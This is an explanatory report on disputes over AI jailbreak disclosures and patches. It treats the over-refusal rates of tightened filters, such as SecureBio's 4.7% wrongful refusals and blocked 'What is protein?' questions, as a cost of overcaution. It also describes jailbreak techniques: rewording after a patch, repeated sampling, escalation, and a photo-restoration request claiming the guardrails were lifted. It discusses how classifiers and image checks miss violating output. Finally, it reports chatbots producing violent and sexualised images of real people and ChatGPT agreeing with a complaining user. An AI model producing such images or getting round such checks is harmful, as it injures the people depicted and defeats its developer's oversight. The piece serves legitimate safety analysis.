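# How AI developers respond when outsiders report jailbreaks: accident, attack and the dispute over repairs

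## What is disputed when someone reports a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent. Most of these models are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok. The unwanted output ranges from violent or sexual pictures to working help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the measures against it are called safeguards. Outsiders such as academics, security firms, government testers and hobbyists who post on social media find many of the jailbreaks. Some of them report what they have found and the developer changes something, but the two sides then often disagree about what happened and whether the change is enough. Drawing on their own dealings with developers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that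 companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but dispute how serious it was and grade its severity themselves.

Such a change is called a patch. The word comes from ordinary software, where a repair often means correcting a few identifiable lines of code. A chatbot's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can point to the one that is wrong. In a footnote to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement about one of its Claude models, Anthropic concedes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. What a patch can achieve depends a good deal on which safeguard it changes.

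### The layers around a chatbot

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. Developers also use classifiers, or filters, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block whatever they classify as forbidden. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers safety testing of that family of models, a fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model that can reason about OpenAI's rules reviews the exchange and blocks high-risk answers. For the two more capable models in the family, OpenAI added a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. If patterns in that activity suggest the start of something harmful, the answer pauses until a separate check clears or stops it.

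These filters miss some risky cases. On a test set that OpenAI made deliberately hard, they caught 94.8% of those in biology and 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. The rates in ordinary traffic could be quite different.

Account monitoring is the outermost layer. The developer looks for patterns across a user's conversations that don't show in any single message, and may then watch the account more closely, restrict it or ban it. OpenAI calls this a "coarse tool" because defenders of computer systems do much of the same work as attackers, and the automated checks can flag both.

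Extra layers of safeguards help only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Suppose that refusal training misses 5% of harmful requests and a classifier also misses 5%. If the misses are independent, both layers fail together on 0.25% of requests. If they fall on the same requests, the classifier adds nothing and 5% still get through. OpenAI trains its refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for this reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests that heavy overlap is common, so outsiders learn less than they might think from a developer's statement that it has "multiple layers" in place.

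A patch can change any of the layers. The quickest change is an extra instruction to the model, which Anthropic can add automatically in the middle of a conversation when a classifier flags a possible attempt to get spam or malware. Developers can also tighten the thresholds for account monitoring without touching the model. A new classifier takes longer, but Anthropic trained one in under three weeks in June 2026 after a report about Claude Fable 5. Better refusal training means retraining the main model, and the gains tend to arrive with the next release. On a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and its successor GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the gain to new training techniques. So when a developer announces "additional safeguards" within days of a report, it has most likely changed a filter or an instruction, and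 the model can probably still produce the same output whenever the filter misses an attempt.

### Accident, attack or systemic fault

Three accounts of a jailbreak recur in these disputes. The accident account is that an innocent or malformed input happened to trigger the failure. In June 2026, for instance, ChatGPT produced violent and sexual pictures after requests that referred to a photo nobody had attached, and OpenAI pointed to the missing attachment, Analytics Insight reported. The attack account is that someone deliberately circumvented the safeguards. The systemic account is that the safeguards have a design flaw that many other inputs would expose.

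Whether a jailbreak was an accident or an attack depends on whether the person meant to cause the failure. The claim that the problem is systemic is about the product, specifically how many other inputs would cause the same failure. People argue as though only one of these descriptions could be true, but establishing what the person intended doesn't establish how many other inputs would work.

An accidental trigger can therefore expose a systemic fault. If someone with no plan or skill stumbles into forbidden output, that is some evidence that many inputs can trigger the fault, because nobody searched for it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a popular chatbot receives so many messages that users will sooner or later hit even a very rare fault by chance, and people post the rare hits. The only way to find out how widespread the fault is is to try other inputs.

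A deliberate and skilful attack can also expose a narrow fault. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one gets an answer to a request that the classifier would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks only a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. A determined attacker may find any of these. The draft scale that Anthropic has proposed for grading the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks also leaves out the finder's intent. It scores how much the output adds to what an attacker could already do, how many different tasks the technique works on, how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a real attack, and how easily someone else could obtain it.

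Intent still matters when the developer decides whether to ban the account. It also affects who is likely to see the output next, because an accidental trigger can show a disturbing picture to someone who never wanted one, while a laborious jailbreak mostly reaches people who went looking. Intent also affects who is to blame, which may be why the argument so often ends up being about intent.

If the failure was an accident, the remedy is to handle the odd input properly, such as by having the chatbot ask for the missing file, and the fault is at most an engineering oversight. If it was an attack, the developer blocks the technique and acts against the user's account, and the user is to blame for breaking the rules. If the fault is systemic, the developer is responsible and needs to retrain or redesign the system, perhaps holding a product back in the meantime. The developer therefore has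 a large stake in which explanation is accepted. Finders have a stake too, since a security researcher gains more recognition for finding a broad flaw than a quirk. Without tests, neither side's preferred explanation deserves much weight.

Developers already accept a mild version of the claim that jailbreaks are systemic. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model built on deep learning, and Anthropic thinks making a model fully resistant is probably impossible. In *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mrinank Sharma, then the head of Anthropic's safeguards research, described the aim as raising the effort an attacker needs until most people give up. The remaining dispute is over how many inputs get through and how much work it takes to find one.

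### Three tests of a patch

The simplest test of a patch is to send the reported input again. If the input still works, the patch has failed, but if it is blocked, that is only weak evidence that the underlying problem is fixed, because a filter that recognised one phrase would produce the same result.

A second test is to try variants of the reported jailbreak, meaning reworded or slightly altered forms, which bears directly on the claim that the problem is systemic. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones the institute reported. The institute still expected further testing to find similar ones, which is possible even if every reported jailbreak is blocked.

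There is no agreed standard for how different a variant must be to count as a new jailbreak. A finder who keeps changing the wording will probably get something through eventually and can call it the old flaw. A developer can declare almost anything fixed by counting only near-copies. A claim that "variants still work" is more informative when the finder says how many they tried and how different they were.

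The remaining test is repetition. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same input can meet a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is 2%, a single try almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success is about 18% over 10 tries and about 87% over 100. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 tries to under 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

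The same arithmetic limits what a retest can show. If a jailbreak still works 2% of the time after a patch, one retry will fail 98% of the time, and ten retries will all fail about 82% of the time. A tester would need 149 straight failures before the chance of such a run at a 2% success rate fell below 5%. A journalist or developer who retries a jailbreak after the patch and sees two refusals has therefore learned very little.

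*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) showed that repeating a request can raise the success rate even without a jailbreak. The researchers gave 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open model. When they made each request once, the stricter of their two judges, another AI model, classed none of the answers as harmful. When they made each request 100 times, at an ordinary randomness setting, it classed at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. A cruder judge, which only checked that stock refusal phrases were absent, gave a success rate of 100%, but some of those responses were incoherent or off topic. The two sides of a dispute therefore need to agree on what counts as a success before they measure how often it happens.

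The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that p stays the same. Attackers who learn from each refusal and adjust their wording break this assumption, and will usually do better than the formula predicts. Account monitoring also breaks it but lowers the attacker's chances, because a developer who restricts an account after a run of suspicious attempts ends the series early. Monitoring is the layer best placed to deal with repeated attempts, at least until the attacker opens another account.

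Another difficulty arises when p is an average over different requests. If 2 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 98 never do, the average is 2%, but 100 tries at each request still break only 2% of them, not the 87% expected if every request had a 2% success rate. Real cases lie between these two. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the success rate vary between requests, following a standard statistical curve called the Beta distribution. In this model, the share of requests that still hold after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on the attack, the target and the judge. If α is 0.5, four times as many tries halve that share, whereas under a uniform 2% rate, going from 100 tries to 400 would cut it from 13% to about 0.03%. Using data from 100 tries per request,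 Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

The two sides can report very different numbers from the same data. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the usual measure, which counts a jailbreak as successful if any of several tries works, with one that requires every try to work. A jailbreak that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 3% chance of succeeding all five times, so a finder can call it nearly certain while a developer can call it unreliable. The 97% figure is more relevant for judging a patch when a single harmful answer does damage, while the 3% figure is more relevant to harms that need a long chain of correct answers.

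### The cost of blocking too much

A filter that blocked every request would pass all three tests, so any claim about a patch is incomplete without a count of the legitimate requests it blocks.

Classifiers cannot separate harmless from harmful requests perfectly, so the developer has to decide whether to err toward blocking harmless requests or allowing harmful ones. Anthropic says it leaves a "safety margin", meaning that it blocks any request that does not look very clearly safe and accepts that some harmless ones will be blocked too. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off the filter, although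 the same question soon got a normal answer. The classifier that Anthropic trained that June blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic says it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

OpenAI's models show the same trade-off. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests wrongly refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

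However, the number of legitimate requests a developer must block to make a model safer depends on the repair. Tightening a classifier's threshold stops more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones, whereas retraining can sometimes improve safety while reducing wrongful refusals, or at least add fewer of them. In OpenAI's own biology tests of the models without their filters, safe handling of the most severe requests rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra, while wrongful refusals rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%. A developer who adds a filter within days will probably block more legitimate work than one who waits to retrain, but waiting leaves the reported jailbreak open.

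## The images ChatGPT made when no photo was attached

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported two flaws in ChatGPT's image generation to OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Both times OpenAI said it had acted, but Mindgard's researchers got forbidden pictures again after slightly changing their wording. The second report drew more attention because it grew out of a request that looked harmless. People were asking ChatGPT to restore a photo without attaching one and getting eerie pictures back. OpenAI partly blamed the missing file, while Mindgard blamed the model.

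In its July account of the second case, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, Mindgard advises organisations to get independent tests of their models. Mindgard sells such tests, which is a reason to look hard at how it interprets its results. But its word isn't the only evidence that the pictures exist, since the BBC reviewed examples and OpenAI reportedly added safeguards.

### A deepfake bypass that OpenAI called fixed

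In the first case, according to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company's researchers got ChatGPT to show both invented and real people in sexualised positions. Mindgard found the flaw on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and went public on 19 February. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), an article on a security company's blog, the researchers started with tasteful nudity and worked up to pictures with the faces of public figures.

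The images came from an attack by people whose job is to carry out such attacks. An accident doesn't explain them, because a malformed input doesn't produce a sexualised picture of a public figure.

OpenAI responded that it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard then tweaked the same prompt and could still get what Malwarebytes calls "concerning output". It's unclear how badly the patch failed, because Malwarebytes doesn't report how many tweaks Mindgard tried, how often they worked, or whether the new pictures were as explicit as the old ones and still showed real people. Both companies could have been right if OpenAI meant only that the reported prompt had stopped working, though a person whose face was in the pictures would presumably expect "fixed" to mean more than that.

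In one respect this case was the more serious of the two, because its victims were identifiable people who had taken no part in the conversation. Nobody has shown that the people in the later pictures exist.

### From a viral request to OpenAI's statement

The second case began with a request that went viral on social media. Mindgard says its researchers tested the request in early May and found that changing a word or two turned uncanny pictures into scenes of sexual abuse, torture and maiming. They reported this to OpenAI the same month. Malwarebytes says OpenAI had apparently not responded by the time Mindgard published its findings on 22 June. If so, the report went unanswered for at least three weeks.

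In the meantime, on 8 June, Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* reported on the unaltered request. It credited the discovery to Kris Kashtanova, a user of the social network X, and described many weird and often scary pictures from people who had tried it. Mindgard dates its audit about a month earlier, so either the request had been circulating for weeks or it went viral more than once. Android Authority had asked OpenAI and Google for comment, so by then OpenAI had a press enquiry as well as Mindgard's report.

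The BBC also investigated, reviewing pictures that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had produced from the modified request, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, described them as "very gruesome" and sometimes sexualised, and said he was most concerned that the request had not specified any such content. Some time after 22 June, OpenAI replied to the BBC that it uses multiple safeguards to prevent this kind of output.

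According to Analytics Insight, OpenAI said it was investigating and had already added safeguards to stop similar prompts from producing inappropriate pictures. The company attributed part of the problem to requests that mention an attached image when there isn't one, and said it was working on a change that would make ChatGPT ask for the missing image instead of inventing something.

The missing-photo explanation is poorly sourced. Analytics Insight attributes it to statements that OpenAI gave to "media outlets", but doesn't name the outlets or quote the statements. The BBC is the most likely recipient, since OpenAI answered its query. The paraphrase may leave out qualifications, but it includes an important one, that OpenAI blamed missing images for *part* of the problem. On that wording, OpenAI did not claim that the whole problem was an accident.

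On 14 July Mindgard wrote that a follow-up audit had found the same behaviour with only minor changes to the request, and that the company was still waiting for a satisfactory fix.

### What the missing photo explains

An image generator normally gets its subject from the user's words, an attached picture, or both. Someone who asks it to restore a photo is relying on the photo to supply the subject. Without the photo, the system has an instruction to make a picture but almost no information about what should be in it. Its output will be fairly arbitrary, and small hints in the wording could have a large influence. That would explain why the viral request gave such odd results and why changing a word or two made so much difference.

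The obvious repair is to have ChatGPT notice that the file is missing and ask for it. ChatGPT could already notice the missing file some of the time. When Android Authority's reporter first tried the viral request, ChatGPT kept replying that no image was attached, even when the reporter insisted that one was. OpenAI may have changed something by then, or the result may have been chance, since the same input can get different responses.

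The reporter then supplied a blank white image, and ChatGPT invented scenes that were always weird and sometimes disgusting. OpenAI's planned repair would not prevent this, because a file was attached. ChatGPT would also have to check that the file contained something to restore.

The reporter suspected that the wording of the viral prompt had made ChatGPT less likely to ask questions. If so, OpenAI would have to make the model override part of what the user typed, which is harder than adding an error message.

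Google's Gemini showed the opposite pattern. It returned the blank image unchanged, which is acceptable, but made up pictures when the reporter attached nothing. Most were fairly harmless, but the third was so disturbing, and in the reporter's view so close to illegal, that Android Authority decided not to print it. A handful of tries by one reporter are too few to show how common such results are. But they make it less likely that the whole problem was a bug in how ChatGPT handles attachments, since a competitor's product had a similar weakness.

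When the reporter asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong, it called the picture "a hallucinated scene" and agreed that it should have pointed out that there was nothing to restore. This answer matches OpenAI's explanation but is hardly evidence for it. A chatbot has no reliable record of what caused its earlier output, and it tends to agree with users who complain.

It is also unclear why the invented pictures were so often grim, since ChatGPT had no photo to work from and could just as well have drawn a wedding or a beach. Mindgard thinks the model has an "underlying tendency" towards unsavoury material, but there are other possible explanations. Old, damaged photographs often look eerie, so a system that imitates them will produce eerie faces. People are also more likely to post a frightening picture than a boring one. Someone could choose between these explanations by sending the unaltered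 request a few hundred times and counting the results, but Mindgard's July account contains no such count.

### Whether the altered request was an attack

Malwarebytes describes Mindgard's altered request as a way of persuading ChatGPT that the original picture was extremely graphic, even when it wasn't. One could object that someone who asks for the restoration of a graphic picture has more or less asked for a gruesome result, so it is odd to present that result as a surprise. Mindgard's own account strengthens this objection. The company writes that its researchers did not specify a subject, "only that the guardrails had been lifted" and that the model could generate without restriction.

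The objection is right about intent. Mindgard was testing whether it could get forbidden pictures, chose its wording accordingly and calls the result a jailbreak. Telling a model that its restrictions are gone is a deliberate attempt to get round them. The company's statement that ChatGPT produced the pictures "of its own volition" is hard to reconcile with this.

Mindgard's defence is that it left the subject open. This is partly true, because the wording suggested a genre but did not specify a scene. The ChatGPT pictures that Mindgard describes include a man sexually assaulting a woman and a frightened woman tied up in a basement, but a "graphic" photograph could equally have shown a battlefield or surgery. The model may have picked up a bias towards female victims from its training images. But Mindgard chose which pictures to publish, and nobody can tell without seeing the rest whether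 there was a bias or how strong it was.

Accounts differ on how harmless the original request was. Analytics Insight, reporting Mindgard's claims, says that the viral version already produced many highly sexualised images, and that the researchers' changes made them increasingly violent. In Mindgard's July account, the viral version produced "uncanny" and "creepy" images, and only the altered one produced anything truly objectionable. The July account is probably more reliable, because Mindgard ran the tests and would have had a better story if a harmless sentence had produced pornography. If it is right, an ordinary user who forgot an attachment risked seeing something unpleasant, but probably not the pictures that made the news, which came from the altered request.

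The push was small, though. A word or two is far less effort than most jailbreaks take, which makes the flaw more serious.

The objection also creates a difficulty for OpenAI, because a stronger case that Mindgard's request was an attack makes the first filter's failure to stop it look worse. If the altered request openly signalled graphic content, that filter, which reads requests, should have caught it more easily than the innocent version. A filter that blocks requests for gore but allows requests to restore a gory photo has a gap that many other wordings would probably get through.

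### The check on the finished picture

OpenAI described the relevant safeguards in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published on 21 April, a couple of weeks before Mindgard's audit. According to the card, a text classifier first screens each request and blocks those it flags as violating policy. If the request passes, a second model, which can interpret pictures and reason about OpenAI's policies, checks the text and any images before they reach the image generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

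That final check matters most in this dispute because it examines the picture itself. A realistic picture of a mutilated body looks the same whether the user asked for it, tricked the model into making it or forgot to attach a file. The missing photo may explain why ChatGPT made such a picture, but not why ChatGPT showed it to anyone. The altered wording can't explain that either, unless the checking model took the request into account and the wording misled it too.

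OpenAI tested these safeguards with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures, in categories such as violence and sexual content. Another AI model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It ran the test in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request before producing a picture and can use tools such as web search.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
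|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of violating pictures that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that both checks missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |

In both modes, fewer than 1% of all pictures violated policy and got past both checks. In thinking mode, the model makes fewer bad pictures because OpenAI trained it to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture, but the checks miss a larger share of the bad pictures it does make.

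The prompt check and the image check complement each other fairly well. Together they miss 3.9% of violating pictures in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode, not far above the roughly 2.9% and 12.0% expected if their misses were independent. But the prompt check only helps if the prompt contains something it can flag. If a request looks harmless enough to pass, only the image check can stop the picture, and on OpenAI's figures that check misses 12.7% of violating pictures in standard mode and 23.1% in thinking mode, roughly three times and twice the combined rates. Mindgard's request was at least partly of this kind, since it didn't name the scenes that came back.

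OpenAI's test doesn't establish how the safeguards handle such requests, because its prompts were all meant to produce a forbidden picture and the viral request didn't ask for any particular picture. OpenAI also warns that the numbers don't represent ordinary use.

Mindgard does not give a success rate for its request in its July account, and this is the largest gap in its case. A few horrible pictures from many attempts would be compatible with OpenAI's figures, but if most attempts produced gore, those figures would be a very poor guide to requests of this type.

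### What the failed patch shows

Mindgard concluded from its follow-up audit that OpenAI had "slapped a pretty simple classifier on it" and left the model's underlying tendency alone. This is a reasonable guess, because OpenAI responded quickly once the story was public, and quick repairs are usually filters. But Mindgard could only see whether a picture came back. A broader filter with a high threshold for blocking, or a repair that OpenAI was still rolling out, would look much the same.

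Mindgard also doesn't say how many variations it tried before one worked. The patch was very narrow if the first rewording got through, but if it took two hundred, the patch blocked nearly all of them. In that case "only minor variation" would be a misleading summary, even if the successful wording was close to the original.

The two ChatGPT cases together are better evidence than either alone. One technique used gradual escalation and the other an open-ended request, yet in both cases small changes in wording defeated OpenAI's repair. A new version was released between the two cases, but OpenAI says the safeguards it launched in April have the same foundations as the previous version's, so the basic design had not been replaced. This makes it more likely that OpenAI's quick repairs to image generation tend to be narrow. However, the same company published both results, and it has a commercial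 reason to publicise repairs that fail rather than those that hold.

Mindgard's larger claim is that developers who train models on offensive images can't rely on guardrails to keep that material from resurfacing. Malwarebytes reports that Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the pictures, said they had left him in tears, and that he thinks the dead woman in one of them must be based on a real person or on images of several murdered women.

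The pictures don't establish this, because image generators can combine things they have learned separately, and film stills, news photographs and medical images could together supply the parts of such a scene. Testing the claim would require inspecting the training data or comparing models trained with and without violent images. The pictures do show that the model can draw these scenes, so keeping them from users depends on safeguards that sometimes fail. That is enough to support Mindgard's more modest point that guardrails reduce the risk without removing the capability.

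The dispute remained open in July partly because the two companies judged the repair by different standards. OpenAI's reported statement covers missing images and similar prompts, while Mindgard's July account does not mention the missing image. Even if OpenAI completed its planned change and ChatGPT asked for the file every time, Mindgard would still consider the flaw unrepaired if some other wording produced the same kind of picture. Mindgard's variants would show that the change was too small for the problem as Mindgard describes it, but not that it had failed at what OpenAI meant it to do.

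### The same request on Grok

In its July post, Mindgard also said that the request and its variations worked on "a variety of other models". It named only Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, which was already notorious for sexualised images after a scandal over edited photographs in January 2026. Mindgard found the problem on 11 June and wrote to SpaceXAI's safety address the next day. It got an automated response and published 32 days later.

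Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok produced images of nude women or bloody body parts with little or no instruction. Axios reviewed the request and describes it as simple, and says it did not explicitly mention such content. When Axios tried it, Grok repeatedly refused to make a picture. Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and shared a video of the jailbreak working over the weekend. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

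Both accounts can be true. If the request works only occasionally, Axios should have expected a few refusals, as the calculation of repeated tries shows. SpaceXAI may also have changed its safeguards between the video and Axios's test without telling anyone. Axios doesn't say how many times it tried, and Mindgard doesn't say how many attempts "eventually" means. Unless Mindgard gives a number, no run of refusals can count against its claim, because it can always reply that the tester should have kept going.

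It is also less clear which of Grok's pictures count as failures. SpaceXAI's terms of service warn users that if they choose certain features or use suggestive or coarse language, the response may involve sexual situations or violence, which puts responsibility on the user in advance. The warning doesn't fit Mindgard's request very well, because it is about "dialogue" and the request was not explicitly sexual or violent. Still, a company that gives such a warning may not have meant to block every nude. Mindgard compares some of Grok's pictures to magazine centrefolds, but such pictures result from a jailbreak only if SpaceXAI's safeguards were supposed to stop them.

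ChatGPT's and Grok's pictures also differed in style. Mindgard likens ChatGPT's to leaked crime-scene photographs and Grok's to horror films and professional erotica, and Axios also found Grok's more stylised. Garraghan told Axios that the difference could come from each company's training material. It could also come from the filters. If Grok's filters catch realistic gore more reliably than stylised gore, the pictures that get through will look stylised whatever the model tends to generate.

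If the request does work on Grok, that is evidence that the problem was not only in how ChatGPT handles a missing file, because two companies' safeguards would have failed on similar wording. Mindgard's request included the claim that the guardrails were off, and both systems' safeguards may be too easily bypassed by such claims, in which case the photo mattered little. The systems need not share a particular design flaw for this to happen. Someone could test this explanation by making the same claim in a request unrelated to restoring photos.

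Mindgard calls the request "almost a skeleton key", but has shown it producing only violent and sexual pictures, though on more than one model. That is narrower than a universal jailbreak. Garraghan told Axios that the technique could also be adapted to make deepfakes of real people, and that he suspected longer testing would produce pictures bad enough to prompt a police visit. Mindgard's July post includes no examples of either.

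## Grok's edited photographs and the test of its new limits

The scandal that made Grok notorious began around the new year, months before Mindgard tested the chatbot. Users of the social network X asked Grok in plain words to put people from other users' photographs into bikinis or underwear, and it often did. This took no special technique, but the company later said the people responsible had worked to get round its safeguards. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, was then called xAI. It and X now both belong to Elon Musk's company SpaceX.

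### How the edits spread

Consumer groups had warned about the product months earlier. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content, and on 15 August a coalition of fifteen groups asked enforcement authorities to investigate Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator. The generator was then a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photos, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that X added the editing tools to its social network late in 2025. Users could now alter a picture from a stranger's post and share the result on the same site.

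The count with the clearest method is in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering either set by content. A Google model labelled 53% of the images as showing someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of the people in those images appeared to be women. The model labelled 2% of all the images as showing someone aged 18 or under. Bouchaud checked that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

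"Minimal attire" includes a bikini picture of an invented woman and one that a user requested of herself, so 53% is not the share of images made without the subject's consent. Many probably were made without consent, since nearly all the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, and 97.5% of the replies were to somebody else's post. But most of the posts in that sample didn't ask for an image. Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and got the same proportions, though with a sample of that size, the margin of error for a share near one half is about ten percentage points.

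Later accounts made the figures sound stronger. Malwarebytes replaced "minimal attire" with "explicit imagery". AI Forensics' own follow-up, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images, but Bouchaud had found only that at least a quarter were.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total at roughly three million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. That is about 190 images a minute. AFP noted that the group did not say how many of the images were made without the subject's consent.

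### What the company said about the cause

The first apparent admission came from Grok itself, which posted an apology on 28 December for sexualised images of two young girls and called them a failure in safeguards. Like ChatGPT's explanation of its invented photo, the apology is poor evidence of the cause.

On 3 January, Musk put the responsibility on users, writing that anyone "using Grok to make illegal content" would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account posted nearly the same sentence. The comparison leaves out that someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it, whereas Grok makes the picture for the user.

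On 14 January Musk wrote that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". That implies sexual pictures of real people were a failure, though he did not say what had failed. When reporters asked for comment, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

On 23 November, the day two US states sued, X's safety team said that people had made the material by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service and working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). In January the company had said only that users would face consequences, which would be true even if Grok had no safeguards. The November statement gives the full attack account, which can be checked.

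The safety team's statement does not fit the evidence from around the new year. According to AI Forensics, users got the images with "simple and straightforward" requests, and it lists "no circumvention required" among its reasons for holding the provider responsible. The safety team could reply that it was talking about sexual content involving minors and explicit pictures of real people, not bikinis. Some of the people who made the worst images may well have worked hard to get them. But Bouchaud's examples include sexualised pictures of teenagers that Grok produced in response to direct requests.

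The attorneys general pursuing the matter think the weakness was deliberate. Virginia's complaint, quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), alleges that the company stripped out standard safeguards to win users and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The marketing of "spicy mode" and the reported size of Grok's safety team, two or three people for most of 2025, give this some support. Musk's post excluding real people is only weak evidence against the allegation, because he wrote it after the outcry had begun and it doesn't establish how Grok was configured in December.

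### The limits announced in January

X announced its first restriction on 9 January, which limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers but didn't change what Grok would do for them. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

In the second announcement, on 14 or 15 January, X said it would impose a worldwide block on edits that showed real people in revealing clothing, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. It would also block the generation of such images where they are illegal.

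The limits had some effect on X. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok largely ignored requests there to dress women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The patch appears to have been narrow, blocking some garments but not others. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private.

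AI Forensics measured a much larger change. The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. The organisation thinks this suggests that X had added safeguards, and it is probably right. If so, most of the improvement came before the second announcement. Part of the fall may have happened because paying users ask for different things, or because people became more careful once regulators and journalists were watching. The follow-up doesn't give the size of the later sample, but so large a drop would be unlikely to occur by chance even in a sample of fifty images.

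### The reporters' test

The best-known test of the new limits is Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February 2026. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* details the method. Nine reporters in the US and the UK, six men and three women, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

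In the first round, on 14–16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the images would be used to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27–28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts.

The rate fell from 82% to 67%, and a standard way to check whether such a fall could be chance is the two-proportion z-test. It divides the difference between the two rates by the difference that chance would typically produce if the true rate had not changed:

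z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts, and p is the rate for both rounds together, 74 out of 98 or 75.5%. The result is

z = (0.818 − 0.674) / √[0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)] ≈ 1.6.

By convention, researchers treat a difference as established only if z is at least 1.96. If nothing about Grok had changed, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3. Two fewer sexualised images in the second round would have pushed z past 1.96, but the test was too small to settle whether Grok had changed. Reuters would have needed about 143 prompts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size.

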